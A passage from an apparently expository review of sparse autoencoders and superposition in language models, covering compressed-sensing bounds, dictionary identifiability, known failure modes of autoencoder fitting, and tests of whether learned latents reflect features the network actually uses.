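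The study leaves three gaps in the evidence for the fourth premise. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features, so they didn't measure properties such as "this text is in French". They didn't examine the inner layers, where researchers usually fit sparse autoencoders. They also didn't explain why language models represent so many tokens with overlapping directions, because their toy model sometimes needed a modified training rule to represent its features that way.

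Researchers can't directly count the features in the inner layers because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a trained network's features are usually unknown. Counting a dictionary's latents isn't a substitute, because the count can vary with the dictionary's size. The smallest of Anthropic's three dictionaries had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. The larger dictionaries either found real distinctions that the smallest had missed or split one feature into pieces.

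The number of concepts a model knows also doesn't show that it has many sparse features, because the model might represent concepts by combining a few broader features. For example, it might represent New York City by combining "large city that is not a capital" with "in New York State", without having a direction for the city itself. Twenty yes-or-no properties are enough to distinguish a million concepts. If each property applied to half of the concepts, the features would not be rare, and the layer would not have more features than dimensions.

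Such a compact code is the main alternative to what the four premises describe. It saves dimensions but is as hard for later layers to read as any other dense code. A layer that gives common concepts their own directions and composes the rest from broader properties would fall between the two. It could have more features than dimensions but far fewer features than the number of concepts the model can represent.

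## When a sparse dictionary can be recovered from dense activations

Suppose that each of a layer's activation vectors is a sum h = Wf of a few of the many directions in W. Recovering the feature values f from a recorded h is easier when W is already known. A sparse autoencoder has to find the directions and the feature values together.

### When the activations determine the features

If two different lists of feature values give the same h, then h does not determine f. In the four-neuron example, this happened with a French poem and a recipe that mentions a dog. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, rule out such collisions with the spark condition, which requires that f = g whenever Wf = Wg and f and g each have at most k nonzero entries.

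The difference f − g can have 2k nonzero entries, so the condition holds exactly when every set of 2k directions is linearly independent. A layer therefore needs at least 2k dimensions, however many features there are. If features are never negative, fewer dimensions can be enough, as with the colors in the triangle. The four-neuron layer has enough dimensions for pairs of features, but the French and verse directions have the same sum as the cooking and dog directions, so those four are linearly dependent.

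The condition guarantees only one answer with k active features, but finding it could take a long search. There are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 features out of 10,000. Compressed sensing avoids the search but needs a somewhat wider layer. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) restate its classical theorem in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. With a suitable W whose width is of order k log(n/k), every f with at most k nonzero entries has a smaller sum of absolute values than any other code that reproduces h exactly. A computer can efficiently find the code with the smallest sum, and random directions usually make a suitable W.

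For 10,000 features, leaving out the constant factor, the formula gives:

| p | Features present on average (k) | Width k ln(n/k) | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 69 | 145 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 461 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,303 | 4.3 |

Far more features can therefore fit in the same number of dimensions when each is rare. In the last row, a constant factor of 4.3 or more would rule out superposition.

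The table uses the average number of features per input, but some inputs contain more. If features occur independently with p = 0.001, about one input in 600 contains more than 20, and allowing for 20 raises the width from 69 to 124. If features occur in groups, the allowance would need to be larger.

Elhage and colleagues treat the compressed-sensing bound as an upper limit on superposition in their toy model. Compressed sensing can use any computation to recover f, whereas the toy model has only one linear step and a ReLU.

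### Linear, ReLU and optimization decoders

The readout already matters for two features in one dimension. Let each feature be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and let h = f₁ − f₂. Shi and colleagues show that the decoder with outputs ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance. The best possible decoder differs from it only at h = 0, where it outputs the probability that both features are present. The explained shares are:

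| p | Best linear decoder | ReLU decoder | Best possible decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The ReLU decoder beats the linear one when p is below ⅓, and it is nearly optimal for rare features. Minimizing the sum of the code's absolute values doesn't help here. This minimization gives the same answer as the ReLU if the code can't be negative. If negative values are allowed, h = 1 could equally mean that the first feature is 1 or that the second is −1.

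Optimization has a larger advantage over a linear readout in wide layers with many active features. Garg and colleagues studied how wide a layer must be for a linear readout to recover every feature to within an error ε, on every input with at most k active features of size up to 1. They proved that a width of order k² log n is enough and that a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary. The required width therefore grows almost as the square of k, compared with roughly k for optimization.

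The proof that k² log n dimensions are enough uses directions whose overlaps are all below ε/k, so the total error stays below ε even if k active features all interfere with the same sign. With the proof's constants, a layer would need about 14,700 dimensions to represent 10,000 features with 10 active and an error bound of 0.5. The guarantee doesn't help at that size, since 10,000 dimensions would give every feature its own. But a billion features would need only about 33,000 dimensions, because the required width grows with the logarithm of the number of features.

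The proof of the lower bound uses the table of overlaps between every readout direction and every feature direction. This table has rank at most m, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. If the layer is narrow, every sufficiently large subset of the features must therefore have a large off-diagonal entry. Counting these entries shows that some readout has overlaps above ε/k in magnitude with at least 2k other features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so an input with those k features active gives an error above ε.

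Garg and colleagues extend the bound to readouts with a bias and an activation function, which don't significantly increase the number of features a layer can store. This is compatible with the ReLU's success in one dimension, where it is exact as long as only one feature is active, because the bound describes what happens as k grows and the readout has to work on every combination.

### Typical inputs and the worst input

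The worst input requires k features whose interference all has the same sign, which rarely happens by chance. Random directions in m dimensions have overlaps of size about 1/√m. If k overlaps have the same sign, they add up to about k/√m, but if their signs are random, the sum is only about √(k/m). Ignoring logarithmic factors, the width m must therefore be of order k² to keep interference small in the worst case, but only of order k when the signs are random.

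Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a limit of order m/log n active features for typical inputs, assuming on-or-off features and a ReLU readout. If the readout has to succeed on every combination of active features, the limit falls to about √m, even when the feature directions are spread as evenly as possible.

One example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues has 50 features in 25 dimensions, with every overlap equal to 1/7 or −1/7. If three features are active, an inactive feature's reading is at most 3/7 and an active feature's reading is at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so a threshold between these limits always separates them. With four active features, both limits are 4/7, and separation is no longer guaranteed. It can still happen, and they show an input with six active features that the readout identifies correctly because the signs of the overlaps happen to be favorable.

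Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives a similar result for linear readouts and features with varying strengths. If the directions are random and there is no noise, a width of

m = (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

keeps every reading within ε of the true value, except with probability δ. The probability includes the random choice of directions, so some inputs can still fail for any particular W.

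Without their constants, which differ from row to row, the results for 10,000 features compare as follows:

| Readout | Has to work on | Width grows as | 10 active | 1,000 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| optimization | every input | k log(n/k) | 69 | 2,300 |
| linear, with or without a ReLU | almost every input | k log n | 92 | 9,200 |
| linear, with or without a ReLU | every input | k² log n | 920 | 9.2 million |

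When features are rare and occasional failures are acceptable, a simple readout needs few dimensions, but the constants matter. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, Vompa's formula gives about 1,160 dimensions for 10 active features and 116,000 for 1,000. The second figure exceeds the number of features, so the formula gives no useful guarantee about superposition when p = 0.1.

The simple readouts are also more relevant to what a network can use. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of h and applies an activation function, so it can use a feature immediately only if this single step can read it. Vompa points out that transformers can in principle run decoding algorithms with several steps. A language model could therefore store features too densely for a one-step readout, although this doesn't show that trained models do.

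One such algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, finds the direction that best matches h, subtracts its contribution, and searches what remains for the next one. Subtracting a strong feature removes its interference with the weaker ones. In Vompa's experiments, this kind of greedy subtraction had a larger advantage on language-model activations, where a few features are much stronger than the rest, than on image-model activations, where the active features are more equal in strength.

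### Learning the directions as well

So far we have assumed that the decoder is given W. If f were Gaussian, nobody could learn W from the activations, because a rotated set of features would fit them equally well. Sparsity removes this ambiguity, even when there are more features than dimensions.

In the simplest case, each input has one active feature, so every activation vector lies on one of n lines through the origin. Any other dictionary of n directions that uses only one direction per input must have a direction along each line. In the four-neuron example, one text of each of the eight kinds is enough to determine all eight directions.

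If each input has two active features, its activation lies in the plane spanned by those features. Activations for French texts that contain a date lie in one plane, and those for French texts that mention a dog lie in another. If the spark condition holds, these two planes meet only along the French direction, and planes with no feature in common meet only at the origin.

Two planes alone don't determine the dictionary, because another dictionary could use two new directions in each. But a dictionary of n directions has only as many pairs of directions as there are pairs of features. If the data cover every pair of features, each plane needs its own pair of directions, which leaves no pairs over. Every direction in the dictionary must then lie in several planes, and only the feature directions lie in several planes.

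Hillar and Sommer prove this for any k. Suppose W satisfies the spark condition and the data include k + 1 random examples of every possible set of k features. Then, with probability one, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly with k active directions is the same as W except for the order and scale of its directions.

The theorem's guarantee requires 14,850 examples for 100 features with two active at a time, and about 3 × 10³⁴ for 10,000 features with ten active at a time. Dictionary learning often succeeds with far fewer examples, but the data must have some variety. If French and verse always occurred together, the data would determine at most the plane containing their two directions, and a different pair of directions in that plane would fit equally well.

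The theorem also assumes that there is no noise, that no input has more than k active features, and that the dictionary has the right size. Real activations don't meet these conditions exactly. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a dictionary that reconstructs the inputs perfectly with k active directions is the right one. It doesn't provide a method that is sure to find that dictionary.

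### An early version of the scheme in neuroscience

Hillar and Sommer were interested in this question partly because of a theory of how brain areas communicate. Two connected areas often have far fewer nerve fibers between them than neurons within them, so the sending area has to compress its signal. Genes are also unlikely to specify exactly which fiber connects to which neuron, so the receiving area has no built-in information about how the sender's activity was mixed.

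*Adaptive compressed sensing* (2009) proposed that each area of the cortex turns its compressed input into a sparse code, does its own computations on that code, and sends a compressed version onward. *Deciphering subsampled data* (Isely, Hillar and Sommer, 2010) tested whether ordinary sparse coding could relearn the code without information about the compression.

They first made artificial images of 256 pixels, each the sum of eight patterns from a known set. They used a random matrix to compress each image to 128 numbers and gave the algorithm only those numbers. For one set of patterns, 95.4 percent of the learned codes had exactly the right eight active entries. This rose to 100 percent after the researchers removed very small entries.

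They then used patches of photographs. The dictionary learned from the compressed patches looked random, as expected after random mixing. But when they related the activity of the code's units to the original patches, they found edge-like patterns similar to those from ordinary sparse coding. These patterns persisted when the signal passed through three areas in a row, with compression before each.

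Researchers later proposed a similar scheme for artificial networks, with a sparse f, a dense h = Wf and a dictionary fitted to h. The main difference is that the sparse code in the brain proposal is the activity of real neurons in the sending area, whereas f in a language model describes the input, and there may be no layer in which each feature has its own neuron.

Based on their proposal, Isely and colleagues also make the testable prediction that neurons with long-range connections fire less sparsely than neurons that connect only locally. Even if so, the information would be equally sparse in both groups, in the sense that a few causes explain each input.

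### What a sparse autoencoder minimizes

A sparse autoencoder computes a code z from an activation vector h and then a reconstruction ĥ:

z = ReLU(E(h − c) + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The columns of D are the dictionary, E is a second matrix called the encoder, and b and c are lists of constants. In the basic design, training minimizes the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

This is the objective of sparse coding with an absolute-value penalty, except that the entries of z can't be negative. Sparse coding searches for the best code for each input, while the encoder computes one in a single step. This makes the autoencoder fast, but limits its codes to those a linear readout with a ReLU can produce.

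A feature's direction in the encoder E can differ from its direction in the dictionary D without either being wrong. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap. A readout for "cat" that is perpendicular to the "happy" direction completely removes the interference from "happy", although it no longer points along the "cat" direction.

The penalty in this objective affects only the sparse autoencoder, which researchers train after the network is finished, with the network's weights fixed. By contrast, when Elhage and colleagues penalized the hidden layer of their toy model, the network itself learned a different representation. Changing λ in a sparse autoencoder changes z but not f or h. The right λ depends on f, which the researcher doesn't know.

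As in the one-pixel case, a large λ makes the values in z too small and sets those of weak features to zero. Some newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active latents without penalizing their size. For instance, a TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest values, where the researcher chooses k, and sets the others to zero.

### Allowing too few or too many active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that choosing the wrong number of active latents can change the directions that the autoencoder learns. Researchers often treat this number as a matter of taste, because fewer active latents give a simpler description and more give a better reconstruction.

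The experiments used artificial activations with known features, whose directions were all at right angles to each other. The first experiment had five features, each present on 40 percent of inputs, so an input contained two on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. When the autoencoder could use an average of two latents per input, it learned the five directions correctly.

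Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then lowered the limit to 1.8 and started the autoencoder from the correct solution, but training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the feature that those four tended to occur with. When the four instead tended to occur without that feature, the component was negative.

A small example shows why mixing lowers the error. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1 and strength 1 whenever present, and A is present in a fifth of the inputs containing B. The autoencoder may use only one latent per input and, for simplicity, has no constants. With the correct directions, it misses one feature whenever both are present, so the average squared error on inputs containing B is 0.2.

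If the latent for B is tilted toward A by an angle θ, the error when both features are present falls from 1 to 1 − sin 2θ, and the error when B is alone rises from 0 to sin²θ. For small angles, the decrease is proportional to θ and the increase only to θ², so some tilt always reduces the average error. The best angle is about 13 degrees, which reduces the average error to 0.153. The latent for B then represents B with a little A, which is not a feature in the data.

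A larger experiment used 50 features, with an average of 11 present at once. When the autoencoder was limited to 5 active latents, every latent was a mixture of features. Its mean squared error was 2.73, while an autoencoder with the correct directions and the same limit had an error of 4.88. A researcher who compared the two by reconstruction error at equal sparsity would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

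With a limit of 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures. A limit that is too loose fails for a different reason. If it always allows the latents for A and B to be active together, two directions tilted slightly away from each other can reproduce both features exactly, so the reconstruction error is no lower for the true directions.

Allowing too many active latents is also easier to undo than allowing too few. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with too many and gradually reduced the number to 11, the autoencoder still learned the correct features, but when they started with too few and increased the number, many latents remained wrong.

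In these experiments, the learned directions also overlapped least, on average, when the limit on active latents matched the true number of features present. This makes sense when the true directions are perpendicular, since every mixture of shared features adds overlap. It is less obvious that the lowest overlap must identify the right limit when the true directions themselves overlap.

### How rare the features have to be

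Even without a sparsity penalty or limit, an autoencoder can compute the wrong feature values when several features are present. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyze a simplified autoencoder that has no bias terms and uses the same directions in its encoder and dictionary. They show that for certain arrangements of W, such as opposite pairs, the true directions are among the best solutions. With those directions, the code is ReLU(WᵀWf), which can still differ from f.

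In one of their examples, the first of three features has its own dimension, and the other two share a second dimension in opposite directions. If the features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation vector h is (0.5, 0.2) and the code is (0.5, 0.2, 0). The code still reconstructs h perfectly, but it gives the second feature, which was the strongest, a lower value than the first, and it sets the third to zero. No decoder can recover the original strengths from h without further information, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same h.

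Their second example uses three directions at 120 degrees to one another, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The autoencoder's code is (0.3, 0, 0). A better decoder would help somewhat here, because the non-negative code with the smallest sum that reproduces h is (0.4, 0.2, 0), which at least ranks the features correctly.

Cui and colleagues prove that, as p approaches zero, the autoencoder recovers the true features, and that this solution is unique if the number of latents is right. In that limit, practically every input has at most one active feature. This is much stricter than the condition in compressed sensing. With 10,000 features, p would have to be about 0.000002 for only 1 percent of nonempty inputs to contain two or more active features. The compressed-sensing estimates allowed ten active features at p = 0.001 if the layer was wide enough.

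The gap arises partly because the simplified autoencoder has no negative biases to remove small interference, and the theorem requires exact values. The proof also assumes that no two directions have a positive overlap. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can satisfy this, so the theorem doesn't cover a layer with, say, ten times as many features as dimensions. For such a layer, the compressed-sensing results show that several rare features can be read at once with the right W, but not that training a sparse autoencoder will find that W.

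## Is the sparse structure found in the network or produced by the fitting?

A sparse autoencoder produces a sparse code whatever its inputs are. For example, a TopK autoencoder with a limit of 32 never returns more than 32 active latents, even for pure noise.

A fitted code could be sparse for three reasons. Text contains many rare words and topics, and almost any network might pass that structure on. Training might have given the network rare features of its own. Or the fitting method might have imposed sparseness on vectors that lack it, a concern also raised in the dispute over kurtosis in vision. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by giving the network random weights, replacing the text with noise, or keeping the autoencoder's directions close to random.

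### Random weights, real text

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted TopK autoencoders to the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared several versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the same model before any training;
- the trained model with its weights replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, in one version including the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and in another leaving them as trained;
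- a control with trained weights, in which fresh noise replaced the embedding of every token each time it occurred.

For 100 latents from each autoencoder, a larger language model wrote a short explanation of what activated the latent. The model was then given texts with some tokens marked, and used the explanation to judge whether those tokens had activated the latent. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1.

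In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and randomized models. The gap in interpretability scores was clearer in the smallest models.

The control shows that the scoring method doesn't give every autoencoder a high score. It is weaker evidence about where sparse structure comes from. The control's activations no longer depended on the words in the text, so no explanation based on those words could have predicted them.

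*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for reconstruction. Autoencoders explained about the same share of the variance in Pythia-70m's activations before and after the model was trained, and both sets of activations showed regularities in token frequencies.

### What a random network passes on

A transformer starts with one token at each position. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the vector identifying that token is extremely sparse, with one nonzero entry out of 50,000. An untrained model gives each token a random direction, and random directions usually suit sparse recovery. The input to the first layer is therefore a sparse sum of directions before the network has learned anything. A latent that responds to a single token is easy to explain.

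Later layers can preserve this structure. If h = Wf and a random matrix M multiplies h, the result is

Mh = (MW)f.

The directions are new, but f is the same and just as sparse. This argument covers only linear steps, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through a small random network with ReLUs. They measured how sparse a code could be at a given reconstruction quality, both for data built from sparse features and for Gaussian data without them.

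Before passing through the random network, the data with sparse features could be coded much more sparsely than the Gaussian data. Afterwards the difference was small, because the Gaussian data had also become easier to code sparsely. A random network can therefore add apparent sparseness as well as preserve sparseness already in the data. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in random transformers.

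### Differences that the scores miss

The latents from trained and randomized transformers differed. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 if all the activity falls on one token, and about 2.1 if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In randomized models, it was usually lower and didn't rise in the same way, because many latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

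This suggests that training adds features more abstract than individual words. But entropy is an imperfect measure of abstraction. The control had high entropy because its latents responded to noise, regardless of the token.

Other comparisons show clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found that interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer language model from a random one. Karvonen and coauthors found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that the results for chess and text differ because many concepts in text are tied to rare words, which a random network can pass on. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare or correspond to any one symbol in the input.

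Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has found learned features. Their results don't rule out that autoencoders fitted to trained models find such features.

### Directions held near a random start

A different test keeps the trained network but restricts what the autoencoder can learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted such restricted autoencoders to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. One version fixed the dictionary's directions at random values. Another let each direction move only as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at least 0.8. In a third, the encoder's weights were fixed at random values, and only the thresholds and the dictionary were trained.

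They compared these versions with fully trained autoencoders on several measures. Probing tests how well the single most relevant latent identifies a concept, such as a text's language. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact and leave others alone. For example, after some latent values for "Paris" are replaced with those for "Tokyo", the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. A training procedure chooses which latents to replace, and the score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others.

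For one type of autoencoder at layer 12 of Gemma, the results were:

| What could learn | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| everything, with directions within cosine 0.8 of their start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| everything, with directions within cosine 0.95 of their start | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| the encoder, with fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
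| directions and thresholds, with fixed random encoder weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for full training and 0.88 with the cosine limit of 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these measures don't guarantee that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

That conclusion is sound, but the restricted autoencoders were less random than they may seem. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction r can equal 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any unit vector perpendicular to r, so it can have an overlap of 0.6 with a real feature. Even the limit of 0.95 allows an overlap of 0.31, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a restricted latent has practically no chance of matching a given feature to within a cosine of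 0.8, but training can still align the latent substantially with that feature.

All versions with restricted directions also had a trainable encoder. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. With random encoder weights, only about 30 percent of latents had interpretability scores above 0.7.

The causal editing scores also need a baseline. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, because it preserves all the other facts but fails to alter the target fact. The 0.55 for fixed random directions is only slightly better than that. At layer 19 even the fully trained autoencoder scored only 0.51, so the near tie there is weak evidence about the restrictions.

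Across the models, layers and restrictions tested, full training was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. Each comparison used only three random starts, so the remaining probing and editing comparisons don't establish that full and restricted training were equally good.

Explained variance thus separates the versions best. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) also found that no other measure distinguished autoencoders as clearly as reconstruction error. The most reliable alternative was a form of probing that used 113 datasets. Two measures based on removing latents could get worse as an autoencoder trained, so they are poor tests of whether training helped.

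However, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. When all features were equally frequent, three types of autoencoder explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost no features. One matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8, while a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of the features.

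The test was demanding because the layer was barely wide enough. The compressed-sensing formula k ln(n/k) gives a width of about 102, even without its constant factor. TopK still succeeded, so the data contained enough information to find the directions, and the other methods failed because of how they fitted the data. When some features were much more frequent than others, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other types 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them frequent features. Earlier experiments with mis-set sparsity levels showed that reconstruction error can even be lower for a wrong dictionary than for the right one.

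### Agreement between repeated fits

If the activations determine the directions, autoencoders with different random starts should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this using the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of two autoencoders once by encoder direction and once by dictionary direction, making the pairs as similar as possible each time. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

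In an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents, fitted to a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the latents were shared between runs. For an autoencoder with about 33,000 latents, fitted to Pythia-160m, the figure was 42 percent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical run appeared in no other run. Some of these had good explanations, so a single run can miss interpretable latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

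In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between runs in GPT-2 than Paulo and Belrose had found in other models. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with about 16,000 latents each and matched latents by their dictionary directions alone. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 percent of the other runs. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs, and about a tenth reappeared in at most 5 percent. The looser matching rule may account for part of the difference, but Paulo and Belrose also used larger dictionaries.

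Removing the stable latents, those that reappeared, damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The share of stable latents was also much lower in a GPT-2 with random weights than in a trained one, although many of the random network's latents still received high interpretability scores.

This is the strongest evidence in these comparisons that training contributes structure of its own. It doesn't fully fit the idea that random networks pass on token identities, because if they did, different runs should find the same token directions. The runs may have differed because Gerasimov and colleagues allowed 64 active latents, many more than one token identity requires, and each run used the extra ones differently.

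Agreement between runs is good evidence that a direction isn't an accident of one run, because two random directions in hundreds of dimensions almost never have a cosine of 0.7. But it doesn't show that the direction is a feature. Principal component analysis gives the same components every time, but on photographs those components don't correspond to the sparse causes. The fitting method also affects how much runs agree. With an absolute-value penalty, 81 percent of latents were stable, compared with 52 percent for TopK at similar sparsity, but the penalized autoencoder explained less variance (0.83 against 0.89).

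A network may contain real structure even when autoencoders from different runs learn different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so many different combinations of the 20 directions give the same point. Unstable latents in GPT-2 likewise occupied similar regions of the activation space in different runs, even when their individual directions differed.

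Whether two runs agree also depends on how their latents are compared. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have the same direction but never be active together, or have perpendicular directions but identical activity. Suppose one run has a single latent for dogs, and another run divides it equally among four latents for different kinds of text, all with the same direction. Each of the four has a directional similarity of 1 with the single latent, but an activity similarity of only 0.5.

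### Features that occur together

Repeated runs can also produce the same wrong features. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, built data from two pairs of features, such as two colors and two shapes, with every input containing one color and one shape. A toy network with two hidden dimensions stored the colors in opposite directions along one axis and the shapes in opposite directions along the other. They then fitted autoencoders with an absolute-value penalty to the hidden layer. Nearly all the latents were diagonal to these axes and represented combinations, such as "green circle", rather than single colors or shapes.

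The penalty explains why. As with the two-valued causes in independent component analysis, one diagonal latent has a smaller sum than two separate ones (1.41 against 2 if both strengths are 1). For strengths between 0 and 1 and exact reconstruction, the average penalties are:

| Inputs | Latents for separate features | Latents for combinations |
|---|---|---|
| color and shape always together, equal strengths | 1 | 0.71 |
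| color and shape always together, independent strengths | 1 | 0.94 |
| together on a quarter of inputs, otherwise only one of them | 0.63 | 0.77 |

In the first case, the combinations are arguably the natural parts of the data. A color never appears without a shape of the same strength, so nothing in the activations marks it as a separate feature. This argument is weaker when the strengths vary independently, but Anders and colleagues found combinations even more consistently in that case.

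In the last case, separate latents have the lower penalty, but Anders and colleagues still found autoencoders that learned combinations. This suggests that training sometimes ends at a worse solution, so the penalty is only part of the problem.

The small number of features also matters. With two colors and two shapes, there are four features and four combinations. With ten of each, there are 20 features and 100 combinations, so a dictionary of 20 latents can't give each combination its own latent. Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to find the separate features more readily in such cases. A large enough dictionary could again give each combination its own latent.

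### A general feature with gaps

A sparsity penalty can also distort features when one implies another. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". A faithful code for "lion" would activate both. The autoencoder can make the code sparser by adding the "starts with L" direction to the "lion" latent and leaving the general latent off. Researchers call this feature absorption.

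If the two directions are perpendicular, this merger lowers the penalty just as combining a color and a shape did. Both codes reproduce "lion" exactly, and the code for every other L word stays the same. "Lion" never occurs without its L, so the merger doesn't raise the penalty on any input. It therefore lowers the overall penalty however rare the word is, provided the dictionary has a latent for "lion".

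The resulting latent seems to mean "starts with L" but doesn't activate on some words that do. Its direction can still be exactly right, so comparing directions won't reveal these failures. If the absorbed words accounted for a quarter of the latent's original squared activity, the similarity between its activity and that of a complete version would be 0.87.

This can happen without any change in the network. The network may represent both features on every occurrence of "lion" while the fitted code includes only one, in which case the fitting has made the code sparser than the features are.

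### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Even an accurate sparse code with stable latents may not match what the network uses. Imagine a language model that represents 1,000 animals in 50 dimensions. Each dimension stands for an attribute, such as size, furriness or length of tail, and every animal is a particular combination of all 50. For a text about a giraffe,

h = g = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + c₅₀a₅₀,

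where g is the giraffe direction, the a's are perpendicular attribute directions of length 1, and the c's are the giraffe's attribute values. If g also has length 1 and the values are equal in size, each is about 0.14. There are then two exact descriptions of the same activation:

| Description | Available directions | Nonzero weights | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
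| attributes | 50 | 50 | about 7 |

A sparse autoencoder with enough latents would tend to learn one latent for each animal. A researcher might then conclude that the network has packed 1,000 features into 50 dimensions. The sparse structure is real, since the activations do cluster around 1,000 points. But the same activations are consistent with a network that uses only 50 dense features and no superposition.

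Adding the attributes to the dictionary doesn't solve the problem. The animal alone accounts for the whole vector h, and so do the attributes together, so including both at full strength gives 2h. Halving both would reproduce h, but the weights would no longer equal the values the network reads.

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Apollo Research distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model, which the model uses in its own computations. Whether the giraffe direction is a feature of the model depends on what the later layers do. If they draw the animal, using the 50 attributes to work out the shapes, they have no use for a separate giraffe feature. If they look up facts about giraffes, a neuron may read the giraffe direction as a single feature.

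A network could contain one neuron that looks up giraffe facts and another that uses size to determine whether something fits through a door. The first is simple to describe in terms of animals, but takes 50 weights to describe in terms of attributes. The second is simple in terms of attributes, but has up to 1,000 connections in terms of animals. Neither the list of animals nor the list of attributes gives a simple description of both neurons.

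One objection is that a network with only these 50 dimensions has no real concept of a giraffe. It can't represent a tiny, pink, furry giraffe separately from another animal with the same attributes. To do so, it would need an extra direction for the animal's identity, and a dictionary could then list both identities and attributes. The objection is a good reason to doubt that real models work exactly like the example. But a neuron can still respond to a particular combination of attributes, and it will be hard to understand from a description of the network that leaves out that combination.

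### Testing which description the network uses

Shi and colleagues point out that a feature can be easy to describe in words without being one the network uses. An intervention is therefore better evidence than an explanation, but the choice of intervention matters. Adding the giraffe direction to an activation changes all 50 attributes at once, so the drawing network would draw something more like a giraffe even though no part of it uses "giraffe" as a single feature. Successful steering with a latent shows that its direction affects the output, but not that the network uses that direction as a single feature.

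A more informative test uses activations on which the two descriptions make different predictions, such as those along a gradual path from giraffe to elephant. A network that uses the attributes should draw intermediate animals, while one that recognizes individual animals should switch from giraffe to elephant. Gupta and colleagues' weekday experiment was a test of this kind, and its results favored separate days.

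Another approach is to examine which directions the weights that read from the layer pick out. Either way, the evidence comes from how the network uses its activations. In the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, the author grants that the argument doesn't prove that methods based only on activations must fail. They might often find the features the network uses, but we can't tell when they have from how well they reconstruct the activations.
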